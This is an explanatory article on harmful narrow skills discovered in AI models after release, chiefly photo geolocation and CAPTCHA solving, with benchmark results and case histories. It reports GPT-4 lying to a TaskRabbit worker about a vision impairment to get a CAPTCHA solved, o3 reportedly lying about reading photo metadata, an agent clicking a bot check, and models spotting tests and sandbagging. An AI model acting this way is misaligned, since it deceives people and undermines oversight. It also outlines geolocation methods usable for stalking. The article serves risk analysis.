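# Unexpected hazardous skills found in AI models after release

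## What an unexpected hazardous skill is

An unexpected hazardous skill is a narrow, harmful ability that people discover in an AI model after its release and that the developer's launch documents did not flag. Examples include working out where a stranger took a photograph and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. "Narrow" means that the ability covers one kind of task, at which the model may be far better or far worse than it is overall. "Hazardous" means that a user can harm other people with it or breach their privacy, even if the harm is far from catastrophic.

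A model counts as deployed once people other than its developer can use it. They may use it through an app such as a chatbot, or through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. They may also download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it themselves. The developer can change or withdraw a model offered through an app or an API, but it cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded.

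In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still struggle to count the objects in an image. They also warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, because models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

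### Why training produces skills nobody aimed at

An older AI program usually had one job, which its developers knew because they had collected the training examples for it. A large language model is trained more broadly. Its developer adjusts its weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text and computer code. No one lists the abilities it should learn, but being able to add helps it predict the end of a worked sum, and having learned French helps it predict a French sentence. Training therefore favours whatever abilities help predict the text, including harmful ones.

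The classic account of what a developer can and cannot foresee about a new model is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at Anthropic, which develops such models. A developer can foresee the loss, which is the model's overall error at prediction. As developers add computing power, data and model size in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, roughly L = a·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and α are constants fitted to earlier models. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a developer can extend it to estimate how good the next model will be on average.

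Individual skills can depart from the line and improve suddenly. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another name for weights) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing scores 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

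The suddenness of these jumps is open to dispute, since some of it may come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model doing addition gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.43 to 0.93, the score on whole answers rises from under 1% to 8% to 80%, which looks like a leap even though accuracy on each digit improved fairly steadily. Scoring single digits would have given testers some warning, but only if they had thought to test addition at all.

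The second difficulty matters more here, and Ganguli and colleagues treat it separately. Models accept any input on any subject, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. To show this, they chose a task that language models were not normally used for and that, in their view, no machine-learning system should do: predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, they gave language models of increasing size the same short descriptions that an earlier study had given to human volunteers. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm whose predictions earlier researchers had found inaccurate and racially biased. The model was also biased. When the description included race, it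 wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

The experiment is a weak demonstration of a dangerous skill, because an accuracy of 63% is poor and the paper attaches heavy caveats to the data. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that an ability can grow from one model to the next without anyone intending it or looking for it.

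### What a model can do and what it usually does

A capability is something a model can do given the right input and set-up. A model's behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, and the two can differ greatly. A skill may stay hidden because nobody has asked for it or because people have asked clumsily. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, which hides an ability without removing it. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its real level on a test.

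AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, is an early example. Its makers had adapted the model for storytelling, which is what most players saw. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players could use the right inputs to steer the game to any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The game's usual behaviour was therefore a poor guide to what it could do.

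Testers therefore need elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Adding a calculator, for example, improves the answers to arithmetic problems without improving the model itself. Every test measures a model in a particular set-up, and users can build a better one.

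Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used these observations in *Frontier AI Regulation* to argue for government oversight. They came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after deployment. As part of their case, they repeat Ganguli and colleagues' points that specific skills can improve abruptly and that there are so many possible tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible.

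A model's abilities can change after release. Customers fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own data, and other people connect them to search engines and other software. Users also kept discovering prompts that markedly improved performance long after release, including one that simply told the model to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before some abilities come to light.

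A developer cannot build a safeguard specifically for a hazardous skill it does not know about. By the time someone finds the skill, copies of the model may also have spread beyond the developer's control. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If someone finds a hazardous skill in a model after such a leak, the developer cannot change the copies people already have.

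The paper's examples of surprising skills are mostly harmless, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Its concern is with dangers such as biological weapons and catastrophic cyberattacks, and it says the models deployed in 2023 did not yet appear to pose risks that severe. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence that users find unlisted skills than that those skills are catastrophic. It also says little about skills in between, which are harmful but threaten one person at a time.

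### How developers decide what to look for

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a chatbot can read the cuts of a house key from a holiday photo accurately enough for someone to copy the key.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. In the key example, it would cover who the burglar is, how he gets the photograph and the address, and whether the chatbot gives him anything he could not already get from a locksmith. Without a threat model, a tester has little reason to test the chatbot on keys.

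A tracked category is a kind of danger that a developer's safety framework commits it to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It reserves them for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a key-copying chatbot would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI works on lesser harms by other means. The categories may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework in August 2026.

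When a danger is already on the list, the process can work before a model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The news was alarming, but OpenAI had tested for this ability and had already set a threshold for it.

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document released with the model. The card is not a full description of what the model can do, because it covers only the tests that someone thought to run and chose to include. A capability profile records how well one model does on many separate skills. Unlike a single overall score, it shows a spike in one skill, provided that skill was measured.

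### Three kinds of surprise

When burglars start using the chatbot, newspapers will report that it has an unexpected ability. That description fits three quite different histories.

In the first case, the developer never tested the skill. It tested the model on chemistry and on computer break-ins, but no one thought to test it on keys. Blame here depends on how foreseeable the skill was. No one can test everything, so one missing test is little evidence of fault, though that excuse is weaker if the developer had advertised the model's ability to pick out detail in photographs. The remedy is to search more widely, with people from outside the company who have different harms in mind. More effort on the existing tests would not have helped.

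In the second history, the developer underrated the skill. It tested the model on keys, but used small images and a single attempt per image, and concluded that the model could not do it. Users then found that the model could do it when allowed to enlarge the picture and try ten times. The developer should have tried enlarging the images if that was already common practice, but it could hardly have done so if users invented the method six months later. The remedy is stronger elicitation, and a fresh test when a better method appears. Adding keys to a list of topics would not help, because they were already on it.

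In the third case, the developer measured the skill but didn't tell the public. It left the result out of the system card, perhaps because the harm seemed minor or because describing the skill would advertise it. The remedy is disclosure to the public, or at least to the people who could have protected themselves, rather than more testing. How much the developer is to blame depends heavily on whether it put safeguards in place while it kept quiet. In a milder version, the developer reports the result in the system card but hardly anyone reads it, so the public is just as surprised even though the developer concealed nothing.

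These histories are hard to tell apart from outside the company. A system card that does not mention keys is consistent with all of them, and only the developer's own test records would show which one applies. That is a reason to be cautious about saying that a company "missed" a skill. If its launch documents omit the skill, that shows the company did not warn people, but not whether it knew.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

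People have also been late to find harmful uses for AI systems other than language models. The best-known early case comes from chemistry and belongs to the first kind of surprise. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new medicines, was invited to speak at an arms-control conference in Switzerland about how such technology could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," wrote its researchers, including Fabio Urbina, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

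To prepare the talk, they took a molecule generator that the company had built to help find drugs and made a small change that steered it towards toxic compounds instead of away from them. The tool was producing designs for deadly molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). King's College London, where one of the paper's authors worked, puts the total at 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and some new compounds that appeared even more toxic.

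Nobody made any of these substances, so the toxicity of the new ones is a computer estimate. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to synthesise and deliver it. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the spectre of AI inventing chemical warfare agents "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a reasonable objection about the danger, since a longer list of poisons adds little for an attacker who could use an old one. But the episode still shows that developers can fail to foresee a harmful use. These specialists had decades of experience and were working with their own tool, which had a narrow and well-understood purpose, yet they saw the harmful use only when an outsider asked them to look for it. Developers of a general-purpose model have far more possible uses to consider.

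The main cases, by the year in which each drew notice, are these:

- 2022: proposing toxic molecules with a drug-discovery model.
- 2023: solving CAPTCHAs with chatbots that accept images.
- 2025: locating a photograph from what it shows.
- 2026: linking pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them.
- 2026: naming the writer of a single unsigned text.

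## Locating a photograph from what it shows

Geolocation means working out where someone took a photograph. Investigators do it to check news footage, and hobbyists do it in GeoGuessr, an online game that scores players on how closely they guess the location of a random Google Street View scene. The skill becomes hazardous when the photograph shows a person who does not want strangers to find them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a man assaulted a Japanese pop idol after working out where she lived from selfies she had posted. The attack happened in 2019, before chatbots could read images. A model with the same skill would do most of this work for an attacker, even one with no practice at geolocation.

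### How a model gets from clues to a place

In April 2025, the software developer Willison asked OpenAI's model o3 to guess where he had taken a photograph (*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, 2025). He had photographed the view from an outside bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast. The picture showed a bit of road, a house with a picket fence and some hills.

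The model starts by picking out details that differ from one place to another. In this photo, o3 noted poppies in bloom, an olive tree, pastel cottages and green hills with no high peaks. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of Google's Gemini-3-Flash on photos it had located correctly. When the model had come within 1 km, its reasoning cited signs in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66% and architecture in 56%. When it had found only the right region, it cited the type of landscape (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). Vegetation can therefore suggest central California, but finding the street usually requires something like a shop sign. These percentages are approximate evidence, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer.

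Next, o3 wrote short programs to crop and enlarge the area around a car's licence plate, and concluded that the plate was Californian. Willison suspects that the model processes a whole image at fairly low resolution, so a crop gives it detail it would otherwise lack. He also thought that the 25 crops o3 made of one photo were partly for show.

The model then lists possible places and compares them with the clues. o3 considered several coastal towns and guessed Cambria, which was about 320 km from the correct location. Its second guess, the stretch from Half Moon Bay to El Granada, was right. The process took almost seven minutes.

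If the model can search the web, it can also check its candidates against facts it does not remember. Shi and colleagues describe a photo showing the signs of three shops, Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes. Each chain has many branches, but few places have all three, and the model identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas. It then used the street layout to work out which block of flats the photographer was standing in.

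GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model before o3, could already use clues in a photograph to name a likely place. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and the smaller o4-mini as the company's first models able to crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning. They also choose when to search the web or run a program, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*. Before then, anyone who wanted a model to look at an image again usually had to write extra software for it.

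### How users found the skill

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, PCMag's *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) reported that people were uploading photos and asking ChatGPT to "geoguess" them. The article added that the ability had been around for a while and that o3 might make it popular.

The most famous example came from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave o3 a picture of a nearly featureless beach. The model correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Piper's example made the skill much better known, but PCMag's report shows that people had already noticed it in the two weeks between o3's release and her post. Goedecke was therefore wrong to write later, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, that nobody had.

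Piper had built up a very long prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error. The prompt requires the model to list what it can see before interpreting it, and then to propose five candidates, with the first and last at least 160 km apart. The model must also say what would disprove its favourite. Before answering, it has to look for neighbouring regions with the same features, because the prompt includes a warning that its first guesses are "sticky".

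Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a test of this prompt on deliberately difficult pictures. One came from Street View and the rest were old photos of his own that he had never put online. The results were:

| What the picture showed | Where it was | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 180 km from the spot |
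| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's bedroom | Northern California | Ohio, offered only as a typical example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| The front of a suburban house | Michigan | Minnesota |

o3's guess about the rocks in Nepal impressed Alexander most. One of his readers objected that anybody planting a flag high in the Himalayas is probably near Everest, so o3 needed little information from the rocks. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* by testing o3 on similarly vague pictures of other mountains. It recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji. It guessed that a path on Mount Olympus was in the American Midwest, and when he showed it the full photo,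 it chose a mountain in France and ranked Olympus third.

Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, compared o3's play with his own over five rounds. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes his finding that o3 named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location. Willison points out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won on total score even though it was closer in only two rounds.

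Such games are scored so that one bad round can outweigh several slightly better ones. Shi and colleagues use a rule modelled on GeoGuessr's, in which a guess d kilometres from the right spot scores 5000·exp(−d/1492.7) points. A miss of 10 km scores 4,967 points and a miss of 1,000 km scores 2,559. Five rounds are too few to show which player is stronger, and Patterson claimed only that o3 was at about his level or better, based on about 20 rounds. Alexander also thought Patterson's pictures were too easy, since about half contained legible place names.

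The scoring rule is also a poor measure of danger. A guess 1 km away earns 4,997 points and one 25 km away earns 4,917. The scores differ by less than 2%, but the closer guess would give a stalker the person's neighbourhood rather than only their city.

### Other ways to get the right answer

A correct guess proves little if the model had information beyond what the photo shows. The most obvious source is metadata, the hidden data a phone saves in each photo file, often including GPS coordinates. Patterson tested for this by putting false coordinates into his images. When he reminded o3 to read them, it replied that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the photo plainly showed a coffee-growing part of the Andes.

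This shows that o3 can reject coordinates that contradict the picture, but not that it would ignore correct ones. Willison relays one user's report that o3 had read a photo's metadata and then lied about it. Uploading a screenshot of the photo is a safer precaution, because the screenshot does not carry the original's coordinates. Willison and Alexander both did this.

The chatbot may also have information about where its user lives. Willison turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations before his test, but later found that ChatGPT was still giving o3 his rough location, Half Moon Bay, which is next to El Granada. The correct second guess in his main example may have come from this information, which makes the example unreliable. He tried again with photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and o3 gave convincing answers for both. Patterson, posting as SamPatt, described a similar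 experience in the online discussion *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*. o3 named the exact trailhead in a photo he had taken near home, and when he asked how, it mentioned that he lived nearby. It also did well on his old holiday photos from Europe and Central America, where his address would not have helped.

Finally, the model may have seen the picture in training or found it by searching online. Alexander largely ruled this out by using unpublished photos. He also flipped every picture left to right, which makes them harder to match with Street View.

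None of these precautions corrects for people's habit of sharing successes more than failures, so the failures that readers sent to Alexander are useful. One reader tried Piper's prompt on ten of his own photos. o3 correctly located a resort in Costa Rica, a valley in Jerusalem and a state park in Maryland, though it needed a follow-up question for the first two, and it came within 3 km of a factory in Detroit. The other six guesses were at least 230 km off, including one that placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away. The median error overall was about 255 km. o3 also placed another reader's photo of mountains in Kyrgyzstan in Colorado, and a third reader found that it often got even the country wrong for streets in Siberia.

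The reader with the ten photos suggested that o3 is best at locating tourist spots, which people photograph often. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb. In his own tests, o3 did better on the beach in Monterey and the trail in Nepal, which attract many visitors, than on his old street in Michigan.

### What larger tests found

Researchers had measured this skill before o3 was released. In February 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries (*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*). They chose random points near cities and pointed the camera in a random direction, so a model was unlikely to have seen the same view before. The models got one image at a time and no tools.

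The most accurate model was OpenAI's o1, with a median error of 183 km, followed by GPT-4o with 216 km. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 also had median errors under 300 km. Eight volunteers with little or no experience had a median error of 3,737 km. The models identified countries more reliably than cities, though. For example, o1 named the right country for 85% of the images but the right city for only 14%.

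Jay and colleagues then built a scaffold that let a model turn the Street View camera and guess again. After five guesses, the average error fell by 28% for GPT-4o and by 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search raised its median error from 197 km to 368 km. The researchers suspect that irrelevant matches were the cause.

Street View scenes are not much like the pictures people post of themselves. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 500 new photos taken in California to imitate such posts, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. A guess counted as a success if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the accuracy at which Californian privacy law treats a location as sensitive. o3 succeeded on 14.7% of the photos, GPT-5 on 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19.7%. When o3 could name three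 places instead of one, its success rate rose to 20.1%. The 268 non-experts paid to try the same task succeeded on 6.0%.

GPT-4o also scored 6.0%, but mainly because it gave a usable address for only 13% of the photos, compared with 81% for o3. When the researchers told it to reason through the clues first, it answered for about three-quarters of the photos it had left without an address and placed 12% of that group within the legal distance, so its original score understated what it could do. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, came close to o3 with 13.8%. This suggests that o3's lead owed little to its longer reasoning, although Luo and colleagues list no image tools in their settings, so o3 may not have been able to crop and enlarge the photos.

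Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using public material, said in April 2025 that the models had "improved dramatically" since his group last tried them in 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, but gave no scores and said the results still needed checking.

Newer models are not always better at locating photos. In 2026, Goedecke tested OpenAI's models on 200 photos from public collections. With a one-line prompt, o3 had a median error of 83 km, compared with 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. He also tried Piper's long prompt on o3, which gave a slightly worse median error of 102 km. The number of photos placed within 25 km hardly changed (59 with the long prompt and 58 without), so the prompt seems to have made no clear difference. This is uncertain because the prompt tells the model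 to stop and ask permission before searching the web, and an automated test may never have got past that point.

The strongest results for photos from around the world come from Shi and colleagues. They collected 525 outdoor pictures and removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Their method, GeoTrace, makes the model list its clues before guessing. The model then narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, searching the web at the same time, and stops early if it runs out of evidence. With this method, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, compared with 17.0% and 48.4% for GPT-5-mini. Each photo cost less than 20 cents to process.

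Much of that precision came from the method. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where a photo came from, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km of the true location. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and GeoTrace to 17.0%. Both models are small, cheap versions, so a stronger model might do better, but Goedecke's results are a reason not to assume so. The test may overstate the models' ability, since most of the pictures came from existing public datasets that could have been in their training data.

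| Test | Photos | Model | Median error | Share placed closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay and colleagues | 1,602 Street View images, 88 countries | GPT-4o | 216 km | not given |
| | | o1 | 183 km | not given |
| Luo and colleagues | 500 photos, California | o3 | 5.5 km* | 14.7% within 564 m |
| | | GPT-5 | 4.4 km* | 17.4% within 564 m |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 km* | 19.7% within 564 m |
| Goedecke | 200 photos from public collections | o3 | 83 km | 29% within 25 km |
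| | | GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 20% within 25 km |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 outdoor photos, worldwide | GPT-5-mini | 29 km | 17.0% within 1 km |
| | | Gemini-3-Flash | 9 km | 25.7% within 1 km |

*Counting only the photos for which the model gave a usable address.

Models can be compared only by their scores on the same test. Untrained people had a median error of 3,737 km on Jay and colleagues' images and 37 km on Luo and colleagues' photos, a hundredfold difference that must come from the photos and the tests' rules.

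Even the best result in the table leaves about three-quarters of the photos more than 1 km from the right place. Gemini-3-Flash's median error was only 9 km, but a minority of huge misses pulled its average up to 521 km. Luo and colleagues found that the photos a stalker would most want were the hardest to locate. The share placed within 564 metres was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of people in public, and about another 3 points lower when the picture showed a person at home. Where the only clues were reflections in glass or car bodies, the models succeeded on 3.5% of photos.

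Researchers have done little testing with indoor photos. Shi and colleagues left them out, and Goedecke's set contained only 12. Testing has also been geographically uneven, since Jay and colleagues had few images from Russia, China and Africa.

### What OpenAI wrote in 2023

Long before o3, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that geolocation could expose people who did not want others to know where they were. The card covered the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI added that the model's abilities "generally do not go deeper than the level of identifying a city", which it believed made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone.

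Other researchers also took the risk seriously. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V to locate images, and marked how precisely the model had revealed the location at each turn. Jay and colleagues note that the makers of PIGEON, an earlier system built for geolocation, kept its weights and training data private because of the ethical risks. By April 2025, specialists knew that software could locate photographs and that this could be dangerous, but most of the people who were surprised by o3 did not.

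The statement in the system card was probably fair for the typical photo. Well over a year later, o1 named the right city for only 14% of Jay and colleagues' images. But accuracy on a typical photo understates the risk, because an attacker can usually choose from many pictures of the same person. If a model has a 17% chance of placing any one photo within 1 km, as GPT-5-mini did with GeoTrace, and its successes are independent, then its chance of placing at least one of ten photos that accurately is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

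The real figure would differ because one person's photos often share the same clues. The attacker also would not know which guess was right, but he could look for guesses that agree or check them against what he already knows about the person. He can therefore still find the person's home with a model that usually identifies only the city.

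## Solving CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. It stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Sites put one in front of actions that a program could repeat thousands of times, such as opening accounts, posting comments or buying tickets. Some show it only when a visitor's traffic looks automated, as Song, Su and colleagues explain in *HLL* (2026). Solving a CAPTCHA does harm only by enabling the fake accounts, spam and bulk copying that the test was meant to stop.

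### Puzzles and background checks

Some CAPTCHAs are puzzles that are easy for people and were supposed to be hard for programs. In early versions, visitors typed distorted letters. In later ones, they pick every picture with a traffic light, drag a jigsaw piece into a gap or click icons in a given order.

The other kind scores the visitor's browser and behaviour, which may include the network address, cookies and mouse movements. The "I am not a robot" box is often the visible part of such a check. Ticking it is easy, and the site bases its decision mainly on the other signals. Many sites combine the two kinds and show a puzzle only to visitors with a doubtful score.

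A model may well pass CAPTCHA puzzles but fail background checks, or the reverse, because puzzles mostly test the model's own abilities, while background checks mostly test the browser, connection and software the model acts through.

### The steps in solving a puzzle

A puzzle might ask the visitor to click on a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, in that order. The model receives a picture of the page and has to read the instruction and find the four objects among the others. It must then work out each object's screen coordinates, click there, and keep track of which objects it has already clicked. If a click misses, it has to notice and try again before submitting.

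Song and colleagues found that the models they tested failed at different steps depending on how capable they were. Weaker models misread letters or picked the wrong objects. Mid-level models often recognised the right object but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models failed mainly on puzzles that required several moves, each depending on earlier ones. After a mistake, some models also repeated the same wrong click or resubmitted an old answer.

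In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold called Halligan that treats every visual puzzle as a search. It turns the instruction into a goal and the puzzle into a set of possible answers, then looks for the answer that best meets the goal, with GPT-4o doing much of the comparing. For a jigsaw piece, the possible answers are the places where the piece could go.

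Teoh and colleagues sorted Halligan's 1,023 failures by cause. Only 3.6% came from misunderstanding the instruction, so reading the task is relatively easy, at least for a system like this one. In 47.7% of the failures, the system chose a worse answer over a better one, and in 21.3% its object-detection tools gave it bad information. The other 27.4% were near misses, such as one wrong letter, a count that was off by one or a piece a few pixels out of place.

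### What happened between 2023 and 2025

In the best-known CAPTCHA story about a language model, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Won't Shy Away From Deceiving Humans*. This was one of the experiments by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, that OpenAI (2023) described in the system card in its GPT-4 report. Because the worker solved the puzzle, the experiment is evidence that the model could deceive someone, not that it could solve CAPTCHAs. Nor was the skill discovered after release, since testers found it before GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and OpenAI published the finding at launch.

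Six months later, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The system card that discussed geolocation also covered CAPTCHAs, which OpenAI listed under cybersecurity. The company had tested the model on public collections of CAPTCHA images. It had also searched samples of prompts from more than a thousand early users, written in July and August 2023, for requests like "solve this puzzle". It warned that a powerful, general, widely available CAPTCHA breaker could get past security measures meant to stop bots, and would let AI systems use services intended for people.

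The card's text gives no success rate, so readers could not tell how close the model was to being such a CAPTCHA breaker. The test was also unlike a real CAPTCHA. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple-choice questions with five options, whereas a website lists no answers and usually requires the visitor to click or drag something.

Users later got Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, to read a CAPTCHA, which it was meant to refuse to do. OpenAI had already tested for this skill, so people were surprised mainly by the safeguard's failure.

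ChatGPT's agent can operate a web browser for its user. In July 2025, a Reddit user posted a conversation in which the agent clicked an "I am not a robot" box from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. The agent explained the click by saying *"This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot"*, which PC Gamer used as the title of its article. In *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, the OECD (2025) classed the episode as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, and found no sign that any had occurred.

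The episode is weak evidence of a hazardous skill. The agent only had to find a box and click it, and Cloudflare may have recognised it as an agent and let it through. In early August 2025, Willison found that the agent's web requests carried a digital signature identifying it as ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists it as a verified bot. It is unclear whether Cloudflare already recognised it in July.

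### Success rates by type of puzzle

In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types, modelled on commercial ones. They left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because older image-recognition programs can solve those. Each model used a real browser and tried one puzzle of each type. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best model, o3, solved 40%, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%.

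All nine models could pick out a named animal, but there were nine CAPTCHA types that none of them solved, including counting dice, clicking on icons in order and completing a slide puzzle. In the slide puzzle, o3 identified that it had to move a piece into place but could not work out the exact distance. In one object-matching puzzle, it used image file names and the page's code instead of the pictures.

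These scores are rough. With 20 attempts, a result of 40% is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. The breakdown by type is also inconsistent with the headline figures. It lists seven types solved by o3, which would be 35%, and five by o1, although o1's reported score is 5%. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between people and models, but they make the ranking of the models below o3 unreliable.

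Halligan's test was larger, with 2,600 puzzles of 26 types chosen partly for their popularity on major websites. Halligan solved 60.7% of them without training on the individual types. It typically took 4.5 seconds to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, within the range of human solving times (3.1 to 42 seconds).

The best evidence on newer models comes from Song and colleagues, who tested eight of them on ten types of puzzle in a simulated web page. They also ran a version of eight types in which a correct answer counted only if the record of the model's actions supported it. A drag had to have a start, a middle and an end, for example, and clicks could not all land at suspiciously similar distances from the centres of their targets. The three models that did best on ordinary puzzles scored as follows:

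| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing out distorted text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing pictures by category | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Dragging a slider into line | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Swapping misplaced tiles | 97% | 54% | 37% |
| Clicking icons in order | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| Average of all ten types | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Eight types, answer checked | 88% | 71% | 66% |
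| Same eight types, actions also checked | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to solving most of the ordinary puzzles. Making five puzzle types harder, with smaller margins for error and more similar-looking options, cut its average on them from 98% to 62% and GPT-5.4's from 79% to 37%.

Scores fall even further when actions also count, but this drop is harder to interpret. The models in these tests act through software that turns their decisions into mouse movements, so a low score may partly reflect that software. Song and colleagues also say that their checks do not reproduce everything a commercial system measures. They report no human score, so it is unclear how many real people would fail the stricter version.

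Scaffolds and further training can raise these scores considerably. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that brought Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.8% on the 225 puzzles of *Open CaptchaWorld* and raised the scores of each of three models by more than 20 percentage points over an ordinary browser agent. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports a larger gain from training, which raised a version of Qwen3-VL, a model with downloadable weights, from 39.3% to 84.2% on the researchers' own puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% on the same puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports 71.0% on real-world puzzles for another trained solver that runs without a company's API.

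### How much a general model adds

Attackers could get past CAPTCHAs long before chatbots could. According to United Nations University, ETH Zurich researchers reported in 2024 that an image-recognition model solved every picture challenge they gave it from Google's reCAPTCHA. For puzzles that combine pictures with a reasoning question, *VIPER Strike* lists earlier specialised solvers with success rates of up to 89.5% and reports more than 90% for its own system, which uses language models for part of the work.

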